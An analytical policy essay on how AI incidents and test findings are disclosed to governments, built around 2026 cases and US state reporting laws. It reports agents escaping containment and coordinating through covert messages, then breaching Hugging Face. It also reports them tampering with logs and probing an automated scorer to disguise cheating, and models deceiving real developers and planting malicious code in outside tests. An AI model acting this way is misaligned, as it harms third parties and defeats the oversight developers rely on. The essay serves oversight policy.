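The Hugging Face breach unfolded differently because no outside tester was involved. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems from end to end. The company also said it had reported the attack to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face did not then know who was responsible.

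OpenAI didn't either. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its research systems, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. When OpenAI raised this with Hugging Face, the two companies' evidence matched. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials, and its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's network addresses. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

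Hugging Face could describe the attack but could not tell that an unreleased model in a developer's test had carried it out. OpenAI had that information in its systems but had not recognised it. The two companies established what had happened through direct contact. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that law enforcement, which had Hugging Face's report by 16 July, linked the attack to the test.

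In a slightly flattering first statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That was true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had contained the attack and announced it. OpenAI's longer technical report of 26 August gives a fuller account of the order of events.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

The August report also shows that OpenAI staff had seen earlier signs of trouble. In May, AI agents in training began leaving messages for one another in an internal service meant only to supply software packages. By 26 May some agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team saw both the messages and instances of forbidden internet access.

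On 27 June a security alert led responders to a hacking test in which agents were using the same service to communicate and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. The next day agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, and they compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

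OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not recognize the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and admits that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In July, Arnold and Llerena had listed the questions an incident report should answer, including whether similar events had given the developer reason to expect the breach. OpenAI answered that question voluntarily five weeks after its first announcement, although the answer reflected poorly on the company.

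The evidence from May and June amounted to a capability finding, because it showed that the models could get round controls OpenAI had built to contain them. OpenAI had this evidence more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but the people there who would have decided whether to tell an authority apparently did not know about it.

A duty placed on "the developer" would therefore have achieved little if it depended on senior staff judging the risk to be serious. A plainer trigger might have worked. If the law had required a report whenever a model under test reached the internet against the developer's instructions, the team that saw this in May would have known that it had something reportable. Such a rule would also have produced reports about many minor events, and the authority would have needed some way to pick out the important ones. (Arnold and Llerena think existing state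 laws arguably did not require a report even of the breach itself.)

Requiring outside evaluators to report dangerous findings would not have helped, because OpenAI ran these tests itself. No contractor had seen the agents' messages, and METR and Redwood became involved only after the damage was done, so the victim was the only outsider with first-hand evidence.

Some other affected organisations heard about the breach later or less publicly. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. It promised to notify the services' owners directly but gave no dates.

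### Whether Irregular was involved

Sources disagree about whether Irregular's tests were connected to the Hugging Face breach. The *Irish Times*, reprinting a *Guardian* article, includes the breach among the incidents centred on Irregular.

This is almost certainly a mistake. OpenAI's technical report describes internal evaluations on the company's own research infrastructure, where the models escaped through previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI hosted. In Irregular's tests, the models did not need to exploit a flaw because the connection was already open. OpenAI said in its 4 August post that the Irregular incident was separate from the Hugging Face one, and Martin also treats them as separate in The Record.

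The two incidents are easy to confuse because OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted the Anthropic review that exposed Irregular's misconfiguration. An authority that confused them would have sent its questions about Hugging Face to Irregular, which had no information about that incident.

### What METR and Redwood added

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. OpenAI had asked for the analysis and given them about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' step-by-step reasoning. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) summarises both documents.

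Outside researchers at METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to their test. METR and Redwood concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers by improper means, and were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could make their results look honestly earned. The agents had also tampered with records of their own actions for the same purpose.

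The difference affects how worried people should be. A model that steals answers is cheating on a test, whereas agents that study the checker to deceive it, and divide the work among hundreds of copies, pose a problem for every form of oversight that relies on logs. OpenAI had the same transcripts and five weeks earlier had given the public a simpler and less troubling account. That account was labelled preliminary, so this need not imply bad faith, but it shows the value of having a second party read the transcripts.

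OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. That period covers the attack but excludes the evidence from May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the days in which OpenAI worked out what had happened. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's own report to learn who knew what and when. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers rather than acting as an independent investigator.

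Forlini also points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents or answer her questions about them. Without the instructions, which only OpenAI could publish, outsiders cannot easily judge how far the models went beyond what OpenAI had asked them to do. Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, published its own report on 29 July, which was shorter than OpenAI's but contained more technical evidence, including code.

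### The Medicare portal

A later case affected the Australian government. A portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, was accessed in June. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September.

The government was therefore told at least ten days after OpenAI knew, and possibly as many as 40. Anthropic took three days to begin telling the companies whose systems its models had entered, and OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. There may be a good explanation for the longer wait, since a developer reviewing months of old logs might find a suspicious connection in August and need weeks to establish whether anything had happened. Judging the delay requires knowing what OpenAI knew at each point, and the parliamentary inquiry into the case is better placed than outsiders to establish that.

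The Australian government was both the affected party and the authority, so one message from OpenAI would have warned the portal's operator to check its systems and told a government what an AI model had done. This makes the gap between August and September harder to excuse on grounds of confidentiality, since OpenAI would have been telling the government about the government's own system. The case also exposes a weakness in rules that send reports only to a developer's home authority, because a report to an American agency would not by itself have reached the Australian government.

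### The UK institute's own incident

AISI faced the same choice as Irregular in the same week and handled it differently. On 25 July it began a routine test in which models had to break into three connected simulated networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, but it had not explicitly told them what they were allowed to do online.

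Some models acted outside the simulation. AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions, two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Mythos 5 created fake online identities, placed malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

AISI published its account on 4 August, ten days after the test began and seven days after it noticed the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms the date. The Record reports that AISI named the models, counted the incidents, said when they were detected and committed to an independent review. AISI also acknowledged that its own instructions might have contributed. It published even though it had concluded that no harm had occurred, which was Google's reason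 for staying silent. It also told the affected people and platforms.

Irregular's post ten days later gave neither the number of incidents nor their dates. Critics objected that outsiders could not verify any of it. The two organisations had made different kinds of mistakes, and AISI's was probably easier to investigate because AISI had noticed it within three days, while Irregular's problem went back to April. But AISI's example shows that an evaluator can publish a useful account quickly without identifying the people affected.

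AISI, the public institute, was slower than Irregular, the private contractor, to tell the developers, but far more open with everyone else. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of learning about its own problem. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after detecting the activity and one day before the public heard. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been behaving the same way in other tests that week, OpenAI would have lost most of a week in which to stop them.

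AISI and Irregular probably differ in openness largely because of who employs them. AISI relies on developers' cooperation, but they are not its customers. Irregular works for the developers and waited for them to finish their own disclosures.

OpenAI and Irregular have both since acknowledged that they lacked a settled procedure for handling such breaches. OpenAI said on 4 August that it would set clearer notification and escalation processes with outside testers. Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as model transcripts, because in July it had to coordinate with several competing clients after the breaches had happened.

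## What contracts let evaluators and consultants disclose

Irregular waited for its clients to speak first in August 2026, and its contracts may have required it to. An outside tester usually has to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to an unreleased model, and that agreement also governs whom the tester may tell about the results. Brundage and colleagues note that developers write these contracts case by case and that the public rarely sees the terms. OpenAI and METR have published parts of their contracts. None of the published terms gives a tester general permission to report a finding to a government without the developer's consent.

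### How developers engage outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practice in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). These developers decide when to bring in outside testers and how deeply the testers may investigate, and they aim to share only the minimum information necessary. Testers must follow a confidentiality agreement and show that they can protect sensitive data before they receive any.

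Some testers check the developer's own results, and others apply their own methods. A specialist such as a biologist may instead design tests for the developer's internal use, and the developer then decides who receives her conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum sets no rule on when a tester may report findings to a government. It says developers, assessors and policymakers still have to work out protocols for sharing findings.

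Charnock and colleagues describe AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, as a set of minimum operating conditions for testing, including enough technical access to assess the system. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the standard's estimate that a substantially new system often needs at least 20 business days of evaluation. That would take up all four weeks before release in the invented case.

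Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for scheming by AI models, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. A law requiring evaluators to send their formal assessments to an authority would therefore have produced no report from Apollo, though Apollo may have seen things worth reporting.

### OpenAI's confidentiality clauses

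OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Under one agreement, the tester must hold confidential information "in strict confidence" and not disclose it to others. Confidential information includes what OpenAI shares, the tester's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any model OpenAI has not released.

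The tester may publish research, but OpenAI must first approve it in writing. This requirement covers "any publication or disclosure", so a private email to an official would probably need the same approval as a public paper. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

Another excerpt allows "disclosures required by law or court order". Even then, the tester must try to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. The wording suits a subpoena better than an urgent warning, but it gives the tester a way to inform a government without OpenAI's consent.

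Whether a tester can use the exception depends on which reporting duty the law adopts. If only the developer has to report, the exception never applies, because the law requires nothing of the tester. It would apply immediately under a parallel duty, and under a backstop duty once the developer had missed its deadline. A clearinghouse that accepts voluntary reports would not help a tester bound by these terms unless the law creating it also overrode the contract.

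The same excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work based on a version of the model that OpenAI has made generally available, but it expressly excludes results from versions that are never released to the public. Testers often use versions without refusals, so their most revealing results can stay confidential after the launch. Confidentiality ends after two years for anything that is not a trade secret, which is too late to affect a release.

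OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so its full contracts may contain unpublished exceptions. It deserves credit for publishing any of the wording, which lets outsiders check what its testers have agreed to.

### What OpenAI asked METR to remove

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June 2026. Under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check the report only for confidential material. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone.

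The report included findings unfavourable to OpenAI. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and METR described them in the report.

However, METR's main conclusion depended partly on private information. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and tries to estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. To conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, METR also relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those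 scores had instead suggested a dangerous jump in ability, OpenAI could lawfully have stopped METR from publishing that finding.

METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. It defends the arrangement as a way to develop outside testing without the friction of formal oversight, and thinks developers should be able to share technical details with testers in confidence.

OpenAI's known cuts to METR's work have been small. METR (2025) reports one material edit to its review of OpenAI's methods for testing the gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. METR had compared the published paper with an earlier draft to discuss how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clearer criteria on danger thresholds. OpenAI considered the draft confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. Sato, a METR employee, says the cuts to METR's report on GPT-5 were details of a checklist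 of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent OpenAI. He says none of them affected the conclusions.

This record suggests that OpenAI has used its power with restraint. But outsiders might not learn of a report that OpenAI had blocked completely, and none of these evaluations ended with METR saying that a release should stop. The comparison of drafts would also have been useful to an official judging whether OpenAI had dealt properly with a recommendation.

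METR also places strict limits on its own staff. Only the researchers working on an unreleased model may know about it or see its answers, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Staff must not use non-public information when commenting on developers, and METR warns them that even confirming they lack access to something can reveal information.

These rules have a practical purpose, since attackers stole one of METR's keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. But the rules also make it difficult for an official to learn anything informally. METR advises the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI, yet its advisers may know less about a particular unreleased model than colleagues who cannot discuss it with them.

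### Payment and access

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or through free use of its models, and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline the money. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, though it does use a significant amount of free model access. Donors are willing to replace the money, as METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

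Evaluators funded by donors still need companies to give them access to unreleased models. In February and March 2026, METR studied whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could do this on a small scale but could not make such an operation highly robust. METR's agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, an improvement on the terms for GPT-5.6 Sol. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

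Each company could still redact or anonymise whatever it had shared, and METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently at any point before it approved the release of its information. METR says its need for good relations with developers influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and made it slower to challenge redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

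Letting companies withdraw silently is a serious weakness if outside evaluation is supposed to provide warnings. If METR had found something alarming at a fifth company, that company could have withdrawn and readers would never have known it had taken part. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers lost one of the main benefits of having one evaluator work with several of them.

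METR has handled secrecy better in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For a review on automated research, Anthropic gave METR a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence affected its conclusions, and it includes a note on redactions. An official who reads the review can at least tell where to ask Anthropic for more information.

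### The 2023 biology tests

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, briefed the White House about AI and biological weapons in spring 2023. Anthropic had hired Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy he founded, to test whether its Claude models could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic said that July that biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours on the work. Bloomberg reported in August 2024 that Casagrande had brought the White House a box of test tubes containing ingredients for a potential pandemic agent, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

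It is less clear who authorised the briefing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate committee in July 2023 that the company had briefed US officials on its results, so it evidently wanted the government to know about them. Anthropic probably agreed to Casagrande's visit too, but that is an inference. The case does not show that a consultant could have briefed officials despite a client's objection.

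Anthropic gave the public a general warning without the details that could have helped an attacker, while officials saw a demonstration. Treating the two audiences differently was sensible, and it worked because the developer and the consultant both wanted the government to act. In the hypothetical case, however, the developer considers the finding minor.

Developers now use such specialists more routinely than in 2023. OpenAI invited a panel of them to try their own biological scenarios on versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that would not refuse requests. The panelists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and OpenAI included their answers in its assessment and in the published system cards. The government and the public therefore receive the experts' views through OpenAI, unless officials arrange their own tests.

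### Who should receive an audit's full results

Brundage and colleagues propose much deeper audits than testers carry out today, covering a company's security and decision-making as well as its models. Under their proposal, the board, executives and "in some cases" regulators would get the full, unredacted report. Everybody else would get a summary or a redacted version.

This division would let a company keep trade secrets and dangerous details from the public without keeping them from the regulator. But the words "in some cases" leave open the harder question of which cases those are. The proposal would be much stronger if the contract specified which results go to the regulator, who sends them and how soon. Otherwise, a board that disagreed with the auditor could decide that its case didn't require disclosure to the regulator.

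Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a favourable auditor. The company would get a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. They also support safe harbours for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices. Such a safe harbour could protect testers who informed an authority, but only if it explicitly covered breach of confidence.

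### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. But deeper access can give the developer more power to silence the evaluator. The terms for GPT-5.6 Sol let OpenAI block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. METR says that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, so under such terms a conclusion on this question would be among the easiest to block. An agreement to embed evaluators therefore needs to give them a stronger right to speak than an ordinary testing contract does.

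Neither company's promise specifies whom embedded evaluators would report to, or whether they could go to a government over the company's objection. The visits so far are mildly encouraging. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI had given them access, and the results were published even though they were embarrassing. But a company can fix a flaw in its monitoring system, and publishing such a flaw does the company less harm than publishing a result that could delay a launch.

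Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September, which the Associated Press reported provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such an auditor would normally report to the committee. It is unclear whether this one would also have to tell the government about a dangerous finding, although President Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

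The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A signatory could presumably dismiss an auditor or ignore its report, though this would hurt its reputation somewhat. The auditor would also need a contract with the company, and if that contract followed OpenAI's published terms, the accord would not count as a law requiring disclosure.

### Protection for people who speak

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, raised similar complaints about confidentiality in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Dangerous capability findings often fall outside this protection, since training a model that can help with a biological weapon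 may break no law.

The signatories asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. That last request resembles a backstop duty, but it would permit employees to speak, not oblige them to.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would bar employers from retaliating against people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The second ground matters most for capability findings because it does not require anyone to have broken the law. The bill went to committee,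 and there is no sign that either chamber has passed it.

The bill covers independent contractors as well as employees, but it was written with employment in mind. It would probably help a specialist whom the developer hired directly. The biologist in the invented case works for the testing company, so the bill is less certain to protect her against the developer. The testing company is an organisation with a commercial contract, so the bill would probably not protect it.

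The "danger" test also depends on judgment. The developer in the invented case would say that it had responded appropriately by adding safeguards, and the biologist, who had read only some of the transcripts, would have to show a reasonable basis for disagreeing.

### The invented case under a typical contract

If the testers had signed terms like the ones OpenAI has published, their report and the model's answers would be confidential, so they might need the developer's permission even to show the transcripts to a biologist. The developer could refuse if it thought the result was minor, and the testers would then have no expert opinion to put in their report.

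If the developer agrees, the biologist reads the transcripts and concludes that the result is serious. She can tell the testers, and they can tell the developer, but neither she nor the testers can tell a biosecurity agency without the developer's written approval. The published clauses set no deadline for a reply, so the developer can keep the request under review for the remaining four weeks, until the model is on sale, without ever refusing it.

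After the release, the testers may repeat their work on the public product and publish what they find. Their results would support the developer's view if the safeguards block the dangerous answers, and the biologist's if the testers get around them. By then, anyone else could also be trying to get around the safeguards. If the original test used a version without refusals, those results remain confidential.

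Before they start, the testers could ask for a better clause, such as one that lets them send a named agency any evidence that the model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer would receive a copy but could not block the report. It would still control publication, and the agency would have to protect the material. The developer would probably object mainly that a half-understood result could set off an official inquiry weeks before a launch, which is a legitimate concern if testers are often wrong. The developer could reduce that risk by attaching its own evidence about the safeguards to the report.

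A small testing company that insisted on such a clause might lose the work to a rival that didn't, so the clause is unlikely to become standard if each company negotiates its own contracts. A law that required testers to report would give them all the same exception to confidentiality.

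## California, New York and Illinois: the developer must report

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires frontier developers to report certain incidents to the state. None of these laws requires a tester to report anything, so a tester who had signed OpenAI's published terms could not use their exception for disclosures "required by law".

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. Most of it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). New York's governor signed the final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, followed on 6 July, according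 to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

New York and Illinois borrowed much of California's wording. In all three laws, a frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

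| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | The same | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
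| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
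| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

Large frontier developers and smaller companies that train frontier models must both report incidents, but the laws set civil penalties only for large frontier developers that fail to report.

New York and Illinois also start the reporting deadline at a more useful point than California does. At OpenAI, staff saw agents getting round their internet limits in May and June 2026, but the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise what the evidence meant. A company in that position could argue that it had not yet "discovered" an incident, which is California's trigger, but it would find it harder to argue that it had not learned the facts, which is the trigger in New York and Illinois.

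### What counts as a critical safety incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the internal numbers that make up the model), changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
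- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

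A capability finding alone usually falls outside this definition. Evidence that a model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon is evidence of a catastrophic risk, but the second category applies only once the risk has caused harm. OpenAI's discovery that Astra could break into hardened systems, announced after SB 53 took effect, also fits none of the four categories.

The California Legislature found that incident reporting lets the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. It is odd, then, that the definition mostly makes the government wait until those capabilities have hurt someone.

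The fourth category is the only one that can apply before anyone is hurt, but it excludes the most likely source of evidence. If a model deceives its developer during one of Apollo Research's tests for scheming, the result is not a critical safety incident. There is a sensible reason for the exclusion, since developers might commission fewer such tests if every positive result counted as an incident. But the laws could have provided a separate, less alarming way to report test results.

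The category is also limited to deception "against the frontier developer". The software developers whom Mythos 5 emailed during AISI's July tests were not involved in building the model, so deceiving them would not meet this part of the definition.

### Risk assessments and internal use

Capability findings can reach a state through the rules on risk assessment instead. When a large frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these in a system card and redact trade secrets or details that would endanger the public. Giving the model to testers does not count as releasing it, and the developer can publish on the day of release, so an agency may get no advance warning.

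A separate rule covers risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, such as an AI agent evading the company's oversight. Large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. This is the only regular channel in these laws for information about unreleased models. OpenAI could have reported its May evidence about its agents this way if it had turned the evidence into an assessment of catastrophic risk. The rule would not apply in the invented case, because the danger there comes from members of the public using the model.

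Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and they can be fined for not following it. This could turn a company's voluntary promise into a legal obligation. If a framework committed the developer to tell the government whenever a model gave novices substantial help with a biological weapon, staying silent would be a violation. A company policy that promises only to "aim to share relevant information" would be much harder to enforce. A developer can weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

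### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Arnold and Llerena concluded in July 2026 that these laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Only California's law was in force at the time, but all three use the same definition.

The breach caused no deaths or injuries and far less than a billion dollars of damage, so Arnold and Llerena rule out the first three categories. They divide the fourth into three elements and find each uncertain.

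The first element is deception against the developer. OpenAI's models bypassed their restrictions and tried to complete the company's test with stolen information, which may count. But the models may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood's August analysis, published after Arnold and Llerena wrote, strengthened the case for deception by showing that the agents tampered with records and tried to fool the automated scorer, both of which OpenAI relied on to check on its models.

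The second element is that the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it. The breach happened during a test meant to measure hacking ability on a specific task in a sealed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, so they consider this element arguably met.

They think the third element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to satisfy. A model that can hack without human help can do more damage, but most improvements in capability raise the potential damage. The breach did limited financial harm and injured nobody, so it fell far short of the mass casualties or destruction that the laws describe.

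This reading may be slightly too generous to a developer that wants to stay silent. The breach involved autonomous cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, which are both on the laws' own list of catastrophic conduct, and it lacked only the scale. An event can demonstrate an increased risk of a disaster without being one, which is presumably why the fourth category does not require any injury. Still, a company could reasonably defend either answer, and the company is the first to decide whether to report.

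More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may need an investigation to establish deception or increased risk, while an incident report is meant to start that investigation. A law that requires all of these elements before anyone files a report puts the steps in the wrong order.

Even if the laws had required a report, it would have needed only the date, a short description of the incident, the reasons it qualified and whether it involved internal use. California's deadline would have been 4 August, 15 days after OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers. OpenAI published a voluntary statement earlier, on 21 July, and its August technical report was far more detailed than SB 53 would have required.

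### What Arnold and Llerena would change

Arnold and Llerena's own test is how much the government or the public would learn from a report. It would cover unexpected information, evidence of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and failures of safety or security, so a capability finding could qualify without any incident. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. They think a wide trigger would put little burden on developers because the existing reports are so short, and that lawmakers could save narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures.

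They also want agencies to be able to adjust the rules and investigate serious events. New York has gone furthest towards letting an agency adjust the rules. Its new office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including more information after an incident. The office might be able to use this power to require reports of capability findings, though a developer could challenge such a requirement as going beyond the law.

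To limit the burden, Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for most matters and fast reports only for the most severe. If a full report would distract staff from containing an incident, the developer could send a brief notice first and the details later.

Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty applies only when a company has assessed a risk, and the law does not say what an assessment must include, a developer can avoid awkward reports by assessing less thoroughly or not at all. The state laws have this weakness because they require a summary of "any" internal-use assessment but set few minimum standards for one. Arnold and Llerena would set such standards. They would also let companies anonymise and combine some reports, so that companies that look hardest for problems do not suffer for it.

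The same warning applies to a duty on outside testers. If a tester had to report every serious biological finding, a nervous developer might hire fewer testers or give them easier questions. These state laws do not require outside capability tests. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties but largely chooses that approach itself. A parallel duty on testers would therefore work better if the law also required a minimum amount of outside testing.

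California and Illinois expressly allow officials to pass incident reports, but not internal-use summaries, to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena also object to this omission, because states often lack the expertise to deal with national security risks. New York allows its office to share both types of document with other government bodies.

### What outsiders and employees may report

All three states must set up a reporting system that both developers and members of the public can use. The laws don't exclude evaluators, contractors or consultants from using it. State officials must review reports from developers, but they only "may" review reports from the public, so a tester's carefully documented warning could go unread.

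The reporting system is also for critical safety incidents, and a report has to explain why the event qualifies, which would be hard for someone with only a capability finding. The laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which would reduce the risk that a tester's report leaked dangerous details or trade secrets. But the laws permit testers to report without requiring it, so a tester under OpenAI's published terms could still breach its contract by using the system.

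California and Illinois protect some employees more strongly. A frontier developer may not punish a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent such a disclosure. In Illinois, the employee can also report to the emergency management agency.

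This protection applies even if no incident has occurred, so an employee may disclose a capability finding that the company has no duty to report. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures with directors and officers at least once a quarter.

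A covered employee is "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition does not mention contractors, although Recording Law describes California's protection as extending to them. It also does not specify who the employer must be, so a testing company's employee could try to claim protection. That claim looks weak because the surrounding rules about workplace notices and internal channels are written for the developer's own workforce. An independent consultant would have an even weaker claim.

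Other employees in California and Illinois can still rely on general state whistleblower laws when they report violations. New York's safeguards are weaker. Lawmakers dropped both whistleblower protection and outside audits from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

### What an auditor must do with a serious finding

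Illinois gives an outside auditor a formal role but does not let the auditor report directly. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require confidentiality, forbid copying or make the auditor read everything on the developer's premises.

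The auditor gives its report to the developer, which can redact parts of it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and the redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state.

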